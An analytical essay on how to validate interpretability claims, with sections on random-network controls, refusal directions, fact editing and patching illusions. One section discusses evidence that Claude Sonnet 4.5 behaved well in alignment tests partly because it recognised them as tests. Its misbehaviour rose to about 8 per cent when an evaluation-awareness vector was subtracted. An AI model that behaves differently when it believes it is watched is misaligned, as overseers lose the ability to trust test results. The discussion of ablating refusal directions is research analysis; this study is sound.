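Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each word at the input, but was otherwise randomized in the same way. A third was the model before training. They trained SAEs on all three versions and on the fully trained model.

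Heap and colleagues scored the SAEs by how well a language model could explain their features. The language model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a description. It then uses the description to judge whether words in a text have been marked in the right places. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the random versions overlapped with those of the trained one. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models. The score dropped nearly to chance when Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a fresh random vector each time a word appeared, so low scores were possible.

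The random networks scored well because they still treat a word in much the same way whenever it occurs. One feature in a randomised network responded to the word "small", which is easy to describe. The feature is real, but it comes from the text, not from anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained model, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while in the random networks they stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore claim that a high average score is no evidence that SAEs find anything of interest in trained models, though they don't claim that SAEs find nothing.

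Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE rather than the model. They set either the features' directions or the patterns that activate the features to random values, kept those fixed, and trained only the rest. In a milder version, the directions could move a limited distance from their random starting points. These SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B and Meta's larger Llama-3-8B.

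| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one property of the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last two rows are closer to practical tasks than to internal metrics, so a practical task can be too easy as well. But the milder version is a weaker control than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so they could turn by up to about 37 degrees. A direction that turns that far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature it was orthogonal to at the start. Some of the control's success may therefore come from what it learned within that limit.

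The same team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so that they could count how many an SAE recovered. When the features occurred with realistically uneven frequency, four SAE designs each explained roughly 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. One recovered 43 per cent of the true directions and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, a difference that comparing their reconstructions would not have shown.

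### The dead salmon test

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested a great many tiny regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look active by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* borrows the name for any case in which researchers run a whole analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. Correcting for multiple tests would have dealt with the fish. It doesn't help when a result is far better than chance but a random network does just as well. For those cases the paper proposes making B copies of the network with random weights, applying the same method to each, and counting the number k that score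 at least as high as the real network. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so the test need not take much compute. If the researcher defines success as reaching a score fixed in advance, the share of copies that reach it also estimates the probability of success under the rival hypothesis that the result doesn't depend on anything the network learned. That probability is the denominator of her likelihood ratio against this rival.

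The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random copies for each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing in every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies in any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the copies only in the middle layers.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations. Here the copies kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the later layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. The random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the last layer. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and the trained model was clearly ahead by the end.

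BERT may still represent sentiment. A random network preserves a lot of information about which words a review contained, so a probe can do well by detecting words such as "awful". The test measures what training added to that. BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, but not enough to be significant. In the geography test, the embeddings were themselves trained, so the comparison measures what the later layers add. The model may have learned most of its geography before those layers.

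As a control for the shop's count of apologies, the researcher can shuffle her labels, which the paper also lists as an option. She calls a random half of her messages "angry", computes a direction as before, and checks whether subtracting it removes apologies. If it often does, her procedure finds directions that remove apologies when subtracted, whether or not she is looking for anger. Random weights would not work as a control here, because an untrained model writes gibberish and never apologises.

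### Fair fights

Controls can show that a method has found something real without showing that the method was needed. Marks, whose case for downstream applications Google DeepMind cites, wants interpretability methods to beat other methods on such applications in a "fair fight", with the same resources on both sides. For example, a new technique that uses a model's activations and a set of honesty examples to make the model more honest should be compared with telling the model to be honest, putting the same examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning on them. The technique also has to beat the best existing baseline, which its inventors may not have thought of.

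Marks and his colleagues wanted to classify short professional biographies as those of professors or nurses, using training data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. An ordinary classifier learns to recognise gender from such data. They wanted one that would also work for male nurses and female professors, without seeing any in training. They used a method called SHIFT to find units in the language model that seemed related to gender, and ablated them while training the classifier on what remained. The method worked, and they compared it with a concept bottleneck, a classifier that has to decide using a set of named concepts. This was the only reasonable baseline they could think of that the task's rules allowed.

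Marks later heard of a simpler one. Delete the gendered words from the biographies, then train an ordinary classifier. This was competitive with SHIFT.

He admits that deleting words obviously wouldn't work on other tasks of this kind, but he doesn't dismiss the result, because nobody had shown that SHIFT would work on them either. Until somebody finds a task where deletion fails and SHIFT succeeds, he will worry that SHIFT is an elaborate way of deleting words. He has elsewhere described a possible test, in which all the chest X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. A classifier would learn to tell the hospitals apart, and there are no words to delete.

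The result of such a contest also depends on its rules. In what Marks calls a "no holds barred" version, a competitor could write some biographies of male nurses and train on those, and he is sure SHIFT would lose. He thinks a fair fight still provides most of the validation. That seems right for showing that an insight is real, but showing that people should use SHIFT requires a setting where they can't get the extra data.

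*AxBench* (2025) compared methods for steering a language model to bring a given concept into its answers. Simple baselines, including prompting, did better than SAEs. Researchers at Anthropic got a similar result in practice when they tried to suppress Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. According to Google DeepMind, the Anthropic researchers' best method was a steering vector computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs didn't beat it, although the DeepMind team says that a year earlier it would have predicted that SAEs would make steering against such an abstract concept easier.

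Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call their results a partial rebuttal. They selected and labelled the SAE features with a supervised procedure, and SAEs then performed almost as well on the benchmark as LoRA, a reference method for fine-tuning that takes little compute. So the earlier failure was partly due to how researchers picked a feature for each concept. An SAE may contain a good direction for "angry customer" under a label that nobody would think to look for.

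SAEs were attractive because nobody had to name a concept or collect examples of it first, but supervision removes that advantage. Researchers who have collected examples could also give them to the baselines, and under Marks's rule they should. A near tie with fine-tuning shows that SAEs can steer, but it gives someone who already has the examples little reason to train an SAE.

### What a tie shows

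A tie with a baseline weakens a claim about a method much more than a claim about a model. Suppose someone claims that SHIFT can remove cues that simpler methods can't. If deleting words works as well on this task, we would expect SHIFT to succeed even if the claim were false. The probability of success might be 0.9 either way, which makes the likelihood ratio 1.

Now take the claim that the units SHIFT ablated carry information about gender. If this is false, SHIFT removed irrelevant units, and the classifier should have gone on relying on gender. Ablating irrelevant units might still succeed 10 per cent of the time, in which case the ratio is 9. Showing that the task can also be solved by editing the text doesn't change the ratio, because it doesn't make ablating irrelevant units any more likely to succeed. To lower the ratio, a critic would have to show that ablating randomly chosen units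 also works.

The tie is still relevant to what the units represent. If the biographies reveal gender mainly through words such as "she" and "his", the units may detect only those words and not gender more broadly. A researcher could check this by testing the units on biographies that reveal gender in other ways, such as by mentioning a women's college.

A baseline can also be a control, if it lacks exactly the part that the hypothesis is about. In the hybrid model described earlier, where a reasoning model controls when a base model backtracks, the hypothesis is that the base model can backtrack but fails to do it at the right times. An obvious control would make the base model backtrack just as often but at random moments. If that recovered as much of the reasoning model's performance, it would count against the claim about timing. There is some reason to expect random timing to do worse,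 because Google DeepMind points out that a model gets stuck if it backtracks too little and goes round in circles if it backtracks too much.

### Choosing the task after the insight

The researchers began that project by comparing the two models' predictions at each step of the reasoning model's text, which drew their attention to the sentences beginning with "Wait". When they let the base model continue from "Wait", it backtracked reasonably well. They formed the hypothesis about timing, and thought of the hybrid as a way to test it, only after seeing this.

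Google DeepMind allows researchers to explore freely for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, before looking for a proxy task that fits what they have found. If they can't find one after a real effort, the team considers that a bad sign and suggests moving on.

A task that researchers choose after having an idea can be as good a test as one they planned from the beginning. Nobody knew whether the hybrid would work until someone built it. The likelihood ratio depends on the chances of success under each hypothesis, and choosing the task later doesn't change those chances. They do change if the researchers see several results before deciding which one counts as the test.

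In the team's other example, steering with SAE features that seemed to mark whether the model knew about a person or thing changed whether it answered or declined. Many vectors can do that. If one direction in a hundred does so by accident, a researcher who tries a thousand and keeps the best is almost certain to find one whether or not her hypothesis is true, so her success has a likelihood ratio of about 1. If she had picked a direction for another reason and then tested it once, it would succeed by accident only 1 per cent of the time.

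The DeepMind team trusts the result because it searched for these features without reference to declining to answer, so it did not pick them for their effect. This is a good reason, but it protects against luck more than against another explanation. The people a model knows about are also largely the people it is willing to answer questions about. A search for features that separate known from unknown names may therefore be more likely than a random draw to find one that represents the decision to decline, and steering with that feature would have the same effect.

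### The cost of choosing among tasks

Suppose a team has five candidate tasks. Each succeeds with probability 0.9 if hypothesis H is true and 0.1 if it is false, and the results are independent of one another once we know whether H is true. The team tries all five and reports only that at least one worked. If H is true, this is almost certain to happen. If H is false, all five fail with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so at least one works with probability 0.41. The likelihood ratio is

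$$\frac{1 - 0.1^5}{1 - 0.9^5} = \frac{0.99999}{0.40951} \approx 2.4$$

A reader who assumes the team tried only one task will use 9 instead. The difference grows with the number of attempts, as the table shows for a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.3.

| Tasks tried | Chance that at least one works if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.79 |
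| 2 | 0.19 | 5.2 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 0.33 |

This is the multiple-comparisons error that the dead salmon study demonstrated, with tasks in place of brain regions. A researcher can make much the same mistake within a single project by trying a direction in ten layers, or by counting apologies in several ways until one count falls. Results from neighbouring layers are not independent, however, so testing them all raises the chance of a false positive by less than the table implies.

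The simplest remedy is for the team to report every attempt, including the failures. Readers can then multiply the odds of H by 9 for each success and divide them by 9 for each failure. Three successes out of five multiply the odds by 9 overall. One success out of five divides them by 729, so the full record would be strong evidence *against* a hypothesis that the selective report appeared to support. Real failures usually lower the odds by less, because some of the tasks may have been bad proxies. A team that thinks so can give its reasons, and readers can judge whether it would have raised the same complaint about a success.

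Readers can't easily tell from a paper whether the record is complete. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that reads a project's code and reruns it. They tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people. The system compares the plan with the code, partly to catch cases where researchers quietly replaced their intended method with one that gave a better result. For some of the work, the rules for selecting data were discovered only when someone tried to reproduce it. In one project, an agent had calculated a correlation of 0.66 from a subset of its examples, while the rerun gave 0.72. Using the subset hadn't inflated the correlation, but readers couldn't have known that from the report.

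More than 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. This overstates the problem, because a missing software package was enough for a failure and a project had to pass a check in all three runs of the system. Still, the failures show that readers can learn little from a written account about what its authors tried.

The other remedy is to confirm the result on a fresh task. The team chooses a sixth task and sets its threshold before looking at any results. If the task succeeds, the ratio rises from 2.4 to 22 and the probability of H from 0.51 to 0.90, even if the record of the first five attempts is lost. The new task has to be free of anything other than H that might have produced the first success. If the shop's researcher found her effect on messages full of capitals, testing two hundred more such messages would confirm only that the effect wasn't a fluke. She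 would do better to collect complaints from customers who are furious but write politely.

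## Predicting what an intervention will do

Most proxy tasks for a mechanistic hypothesis test the prediction that, if the hypothesis is right, changing a certain part of the model will change a certain behaviour. The shop's researcher, for example, predicted that subtracting her direction would reduce apologies. If the prediction comes true, she knows that she can control the behaviour from that part of the model, but she may still be wrong about how the model produces the behaviour without intervention.

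Four of the field's best-known predictions are of this kind. All four came true, and each success had more than one possible explanation.

### Refusal as a single direction

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues proposed that a single direction in a model's activations mediates these refusals. They found the direction the same way the shop's researcher found hers, using harmful and harmless instructions instead of angry and calm messages. They tested this on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

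Two predictions follow from the hypothesis, and both held. If refusals depend on this direction, a model should stop refusing harmful requests when researchers ablate the direction. If the direction is enough to cause a refusal, the model should refuse harmless requests when researchers add it.

Ablation showed that the refusals needed something along the direction, and addition showed that a shift along it was enough to cause a refusal. Neither result shows what the direction represents. It could be the judgement that a request is harmful, the decision to refuse, or only the tone in which refusals usually begin.

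If a direction encodes only refusal, ablating it should also leave other behaviour unchanged. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, checked this on seven models with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Ablating the direction found by averaging lowered scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points. They then trained another direction to control refusal, with a penalty for changing the model's replies to harmless requests. Ablating that direction lowered scores by only 1.8 to 4.4 points, so the direction found by averaging probably encoded something besides refusal.

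*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) examined whether a direction that causes refusals represents harmfulness. The researchers computed one direction for harmfulness, from activations at the end of the user's instruction, and another for refusal. Adding either direction made Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, so counting refusals could not distinguish them. But in Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. On a prompting task designed to distinguish them, the two directions pushed the model's replies in opposite ways.

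*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar test on newer models. Adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33 per cent of a Qwen model's judgements and 23 per cent of a Llama model's. But when the researchers repeated the Llama test with pushes of matched size and a random direction for comparison, the harmfulness direction reversed no judgements and moved the replies towards "safe". The paper therefore bases its causal claim on Qwen alone. It also attributes an earlier null result to the size of the push, so a badly chosen strength can evidently produce a false negative as well as a false positive.

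Wollschläger and colleagues dispute that a single direction controls refusal. They used an automated search that adjusted a vector until adding it caused refusals and ablating it prevented them. They found several such directions, and also cones, which are sets of directions built from a few perpendicular ones, in which every direction controls refusal. Two perpendicular directions can still interact, because later layers may mix them, so that ablating one changes how active the other is. They therefore looked for directions that are unaffected by ablating the others, and found more than one.

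Wollschläger and colleagues' evidence does not establish their conclusion that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Their search rewarded any vector with the right effect on the output, and they trained it on sample replies produced using the original direction. It could therefore have found several ways to control one mechanism, and it could also have found ways to control refusal that the model never uses by itself.

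In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied refusals unrelated to harm, such as refusals of requests that are incomplete or assume the model has a body. They computed a direction from each of 11 sets of prompts. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. To test them, the team chose 200 requests so that the unmodified model refused half of those it should decline and half of those it should answer. The table gives some of the results for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

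| Refusals that the direction came from | Refused after adding it, of requests to decline (%) | Refused after adding it, of requests to answer (%) | Refusals removed by ablating it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content in general | 100 | 100 | 1.8 |
| Hate speech | 100 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100 | 97 | 0.4 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 | 94 | 0.0 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 98 | 97 | 3.1 |
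| A mixture of all 11 sets | not given | not given | 81.1 |

Adding any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse almost everything. Directions built from random SAE features had much weaker effects, so not every added direction causes refusals. But the model refusing when a particular direction is added is weak evidence that it is *the* refusal direction, because the other ten pass the same test.

Ablation distinguished the directions more clearly. On Gemma, no direction from a single set removed more than about 14 per cent of refusals, while the mixed direction removed 81 per cent. The mixed direction removed 87 per cent on Qwen and 70 per cent on Llama, although three of the single-set directions also removed about half or more on Qwen. Since the mixed direction is still one direction, these results support the claim that ablating one direction can prevent most refusals. They also count against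 the assumption that harmful requests alone are enough to find that direction.

The low figures for single sets call for some caution. Joad and colleagues also report that ablating the direction for harmful content made refusals of harmful requests collapse, while 30 to 50 per cent of the other kinds of refusal remained. That result is hard to reconcile with a figure of 1.8 per cent on the pooled test, even though the two tests used different requests.

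The count of refusals also missed differences in how the model refused. When the team added the direction from requests that treat the model as human, the model tended to stress that it was not a person. The direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and directions from harmful requests produced warnings about safety or the law. A classifier that records only "refused" or "complied" gives all of these replies the same score. Reading fifty replies would have revealed more about what each direction represents than the refusal rate did.

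Backup features can also make the results of an ablation test misleading. Joad and colleagues cite 2026 work by Prakash and colleagues on "hydra" features, which promote refusal but stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier features. A model may therefore keep refusing after an ablation has removed the usual cause of its refusals.

There is good evidence for Arditi and colleagues' claim about control, since a single direction, chosen with some care, can turn most refusals on or off in the models researchers have tested. Support is weaker for the claim that refusal *is* one direction inside the model, because a harmfulness direction and several kinds of refusal directions can all produce the same outward result.

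### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

With refusal, everyone could see what the model did before and after the intervention and agree on what it meant. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a harder case because the intervention was meant to reveal how the model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it.

In Anthropic's alignment tests, the model's rate of misbehaviour rose from 0 to roughly 8 per cent when researchers subtracted the steering vector for evaluation awareness. Either the model had been behaving well because it recognised the tests, or the vector also contained something related to misalignment and subtracting it caused the misbehaviour.

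According to Google DeepMind, the vector only partly solved the problem of awareness. So if awareness was hiding misbehaviour, 8 per cent is probably an underestimate of how often the model would misbehave if it thought these situations were real. If the vector created the misbehaviour, the true rate could be zero. A company deciding whether to release the model would want to know which explanation is right.

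Such a vector could contain more than awareness of being tested. It was computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts, so it includes every difference between the two. If only the prompt that looks like a test contains a moral dilemma, the vector would also include some of the model's ethical caution, and subtracting it would make the model less careful whether or not it detected signs of a test. A control with random vectors of the same size would rule out a general disturbance as the cause, but not a loss of ethical caution, because a random vector is unlikely to contain any.

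To separate the two explanations, researchers would need situations that the model takes to be real. The table shows what each explanation predicts. Anthropic's researchers measured the rates in the first two columns, and the other two are idealised predictions.

| Explanation | Recognised test, no steering | Recognised test, vector subtracted | Unrecognised test, no steering | Unrecognised test, vector subtracted |
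|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness was hiding misbehaviour | 0% | 8% | 8% or more | No further rise |
| The vector creates misbehaviour | 0% | 8% | 0% | About 8% |

The test in the third column is more convincing because it needs no steering. It is also the hardest to carry out, because the original problem was that the model recognised the tests. Researchers could instead use transcripts of ordinary use, which give the model no sign of a test, and check whether subtracting the vector makes it behave worse. If so, subtracting the vector does more than remove the model's awareness of being tested.

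Researchers could also compute a separate direction for misalignment from prompts unrelated to tests, remove that direction from the awareness vector, and steer with the remainder. If misbehaviour still rose to about 8 per cent, misalignment content in the vector would be a much less plausible explanation. It would remain possible, since the separate direction might have missed the relevant content.

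The DeepMind team doubts that the vector created the misbehaviour, and there is some independent reason to agree. Misalignment suddenly fell to zero on tests that had been finding it, and awareness could explain the drop. A real improvement in the model could also explain it, so this reason is not decisive.

The team also says the project was not interpretability in the strict sense, because the researchers worked with the model's internals mainly to control it and had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening. That seems a fair description of the method. But the conclusion that Sonnet 4.5 "did in fact show" misalignment at a rate of 8 per cent is a claim about why the rate changed, so it depends on the mechanism. An auditor can't ignore the mechanism, though someone who only wanted a model that misbehaves more often in tests could.

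### Storing a fact and editing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues asked where a language model stores a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They first ran the model on a sentence about the Space Needle and saved all its activations. Then they added noise to the words "Space Needle" at the input, which made the model much less likely to answer "Seattle". Finally, they restored one saved activation at a time and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered. They called this method causal tracing, a term Millière and Buckner treat as another name for activation patching.

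Restoring the middle-layer activations at the last word of the subject's name recovered much of the probability the model had given the correct answer. Much of the effect came from the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a layer that process each position in the text separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that these middle MLPs look up facts about the subject.

If that is right, rewriting an MLP there should change the fact. Their editing method, ROME, treats one of the MLP's weight matrices W as a memory. An input vector k stands for the subject, and the output Wk carries what the model knows about it. To make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the researcher finds an output v that leads later layers to answer "Rome", and changes W so that k now produces v. In its simplest form the change is

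$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

and multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. ROME adds a correction so that outputs for other inputs change as little as possible.

After the edits, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one every time with the original wording and about 96 per cent of the time with paraphrases. For similar subjects that should not have changed, it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the new one about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent before the edits. Many readers took these results as confirmation that the middle layers store facts.

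But the equation holds for any matrix W, whether or not W stored anything about the Eiffel Tower. Each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers take as input. An edit to a layer that had nothing to do with the fact can therefore add "Rome" strongly enough to outweigh a "Paris" that comes from somewhere else, as long as later layers can use the edited layer's output.

The good results on similar subjects don't show that the edited layer stored the original fact. The edit takes effect when the input resembles k, which represents the Eiffel Tower, so it mostly doesn't affect questions about the Louvre. The method would be this selective even in a layer that had never stored either fact.

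*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023) tested the link between the two steps. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, and editing works best where the fact is stored, then edits should succeed most often in the layers where tracing found the largest effect for that fact. Across many facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero. The choice of layer explained about 95 per cent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised that figure by about a tenth of a percentage point.

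They also changed the editing task to match what tracing measures more closely, for instance by trying to erase a fact instead of replacing it. A clear link appeared in only one variant, in which the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite noise on the subject. Even there, tracing explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

Both original results were correct. Restoring those activations did bring back the answer, and editing those layers did change it. The mistake was to assume that both results measured where the fact is stored. Meng and colleagues' prediction was a weak test of that assumption because edits in other layers also worked. Finding this out required editing layers where, under the hypothesis, edits should work less well.

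### A patch through a dormant pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov and colleagues (2023) found a related problem with subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one or a few chosen directions. Ordinary activation patching replaces the whole activation. If subspace patching changes the output as predicted, it is natural to conclude that the model uses the chosen directions to represent the feature in question.

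This can go wrong with just two numbers in the shop's model. Suppose the first number is 1 for angry messages and −1 for calm ones, but no later layer uses it. The second number is 0 on every real message, but if it rose to 1, the later layers would write an apology. The model's actual apologies come from a different part of the network. Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of direction causally disconnected and the second dormant.

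An angry message has activations (1, 0) and a calm one (−1, 0). The researcher patches along the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two numbers equally. The calm message's activations become

$$(-1,0) + \bigl[\bigl((1,0)-(-1,0)\bigr)\cdot u\bigr]\,u = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1)$$

The two messages differ only in the first number, but patching along the diagonal changes both. The second number is now 1, so the model apologises to a calm customer.

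| Part replaced in the calm message | Activations afterwards | Does the model apologise? |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (1, 0) | No |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | No |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | No |
| Only the part along the diagonal | (0, 1) | Yes |

The third row should make her suspicious. Replacing both numbers gives the calm message exactly the activations of an angry one, at least in these two places, yet it has no effect. The patch that works replaces only one number, and it creates a pair of values, (0, 1), that no real message produces.

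Some methods use optimisation to find the direction that changes the output most when patched. In this example, such a search would settle on a mixture like the diagonal, because neither number has any effect alone. Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this in GPT-2, on the task of completing a sentence such as "John gave a drink to" with the recipient's name. Patching a direction inside one MLP layer clearly affected the model's answer, although patching the entire layer had hardly any effect.

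They also connected this to fact editing. A small weight change of the kind ROME makes can have nearly the same effect as a subspace patch. If the patch can work through a dormant pathway, so can the edit, which would explain why editing succeeds in layers where tracing finds little.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu and colleagues objected to the word "illusion". They argued that Makelov and colleagues define it so broadly that it covers explanations anyone would want to accept, and that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice resulted from how they trained and evaluated their directions.

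A change to the example shows the force of the first objection. Let both numbers be 1 for angry messages and −1 for calm ones, and let the later layers read only the first. Patching a calm message along the diagonal changes (−1, −1) to (1, 1), which is precisely what an angry message looks like, and the model apologises as it normally would. This seems a perfectly good explanation. Yet the diagonal still splits into a disconnected part and a dormant one:

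$$(1,1) = (0,2) + (1,-1)$$

The later layers don't use the second number, so (0, 2) is disconnected. The difference between the two numbers is always zero on real messages, so (1, −1) is dormant, although moving along it would change the first number and therefore the apology. If such a split were enough to make an explanation an illusion, this explanation would be an illusion too.

Wu and colleagues are right that a split alone proves little, but their reply doesn't remove the danger in the original example. The two examples differ in ways that a researcher can check. In the second, patching both numbers works as well as patching the diagonal, and real messages produce the patched activations. Makelov and colleagues themselves describe a successful case on the same GPT-2 task, where earlier work on the circuit had suggested where the relevant information should be. Lin and Liu call the missing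 assumption "pathway exclusivity", meaning that the patch doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits. Comparing a subspace patch with a patch of the whole component is an easy way to start testing it.

### From control to mechanism

When researchers control a behaviour by changing part of a model, they show that the part can causally affect the behaviour, at least under the conditions of the test. A probe can't show this, and for some purposes it is enough. But it doesn't show that the model uses the same causal route without the intervention, that the part represents what its label suggests, or that changing a different part wouldn't have worked as well. Each of these claims has further implications that researchers can test.

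Specificity is the most familiar of these further predictions. An intervention should change the behaviour in question and leave the rest alone, as the shop's researcher checks when she asks about opening hours. Predicting the *direction* of the change in two opposite interventions is more demanding. Millière and Buckner describe a 2021 experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues on whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses to choose between singular and plural verbs. In "the keys that the man holds are old", "are" has to agree with "keys", outside the clause, and not with "man", inside it. The researchers edited the model's representation at the verb in two ways, so that it encoded a position either inside the clause or more firmly outside it. If BERT uses the boundary properly, the first edit should produce more errors and the second fewer. Random damage might well produce more errors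 but is unlikely to reduce them.

An intervention's specificity has to come from the model, however, rather than the method. ROME's edits left facts about the Louvre unchanged because the researchers had tied the edit to the Eiffel Tower, so the result is weak evidence of where the model stores its facts. The simplest way to check whether an intervention would be equally selective in the wrong part of the model is to try it there.

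A transfer test checks whether the effect holds beyond the examples on which researchers found it. Joshi and colleagues point to cases where an ablation suppressed a behaviour on the test set but the circuit proved brittle on other data. Results for refusal are mixed. Intervening on the direction for harmful content left many other kinds of refusal in place, and the effect of the harmfulness direction on judgements held for a Qwen model but not for a Llama model under stricter conditions. But Joad and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues suggesting that refusal directions from chat models carry over to their base models. This makes it less likely that such a direction is an accident of one round of training.

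What should transfer to a new model depends on the hypothesis. Hu and colleagues report that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same across training and model sizes while the components that implement it change. The exact direction found in one model may therefore have no effect in another, even though both models refuse in the same way. A researcher who claims that models first judge harm and then decide whether to refuse should predict that the new model has two directions with those roles, and then look for them. The result should also hold when measured in other ways, since patching results can vary with how researchers corrupt the input and which score they use.

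The most informative predictions often concern what happens between the intervention and the output. Induction heads, which Millière and Buckner use as a case study, are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. Given the text "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head attends to the word that followed the first "cat" and makes "sat" more likely. If this account is right, the head should attend to "sat", do the same with sequences of words that the model has never seen together, and stop doing so if researchers remove the information about which word came before "sat". A steering vector that only made "sat" more likely would not meet any of these predictions.

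A similar test applies to the hypothesis that a model's judgement of harm leads to its decision to refuse. If the hypothesis is right, adding the harmfulness direction in an early layer should raise activity along the refusal direction in later ones. Holding that later activity at its usual level should then prevent most of the resulting refusals. If the refusals continued, the harmfulness direction would have to be causing them by some other route that the hypothesis leaves out. The hypothesis also predicts that adding the refusal direction should not make the model judge a harmless request to be harmful.

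## Testing on models built with a known answer

Researchers could not check the claims about refusal against a known answer, because nobody designed how those models refuse. They can avoid this problem by building a model with a mechanism or secret they chose, then testing whether a method finds it.

Researchers usually have to give up some certainty about the answer to get a more realistic model. Someone who writes a network's circuit by hand knows exactly what each part does, but handwritten networks are tiny and artificial. Someone who fine-tunes a language model to flatter its users gets a model that is nearly the same as a commercial one. They know what the training data contained and can watch the model flatter people, but they know no more than anyone else about which parts produce the flattery.

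### Networks with a known circuit

Tracr provides the most exact known answers. It compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Because a person wrote the program, researchers know which component carries out each step. But the compiled weights need not resemble those that training would find, and a method might do well on compiled networks only because they are unusually tidy. InterpBench, a later collection, instead uses networks trained to implement a given circuit.

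For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this second kind. It uses a circuit chosen in advance to complete sentences with the right name. This is the same task on which Makelov and colleagues found their misleading patches. A circuit-finding method scores every connection in the network for importance. Because the true circuit is known, the method can be graded by how often it scores a random connection inside the circuit higher than a random one outside it. A perfect method gets 1, and guessing should get about 0.5.

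For ordinary models, Mueller and colleagues had to measure something else. They keep a proposed circuit C, replace the activations everywhere else with ones from a different prompt, and calculate how much of the model's behaviour survives:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m is the gap between the model's scores for two candidate answers, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If f is 1, the circuit separates the two answers as well as the whole model does. They repeat this for circuits of many sizes, where k is the share of connections kept, and add up the distance from 1:

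$$D = \int_0^1 \bigl|1 - f(C_k)\bigr|\,dk$$

The table compares the two kinds of result on the same task.

| How the method scores connections | Finds the known circuit (higher is better) | D on GPT-2 (lower is better) | D on Qwen 2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patches each one in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Quick estimate of patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
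| Quick estimate, using average activations | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Slower, more careful estimate | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

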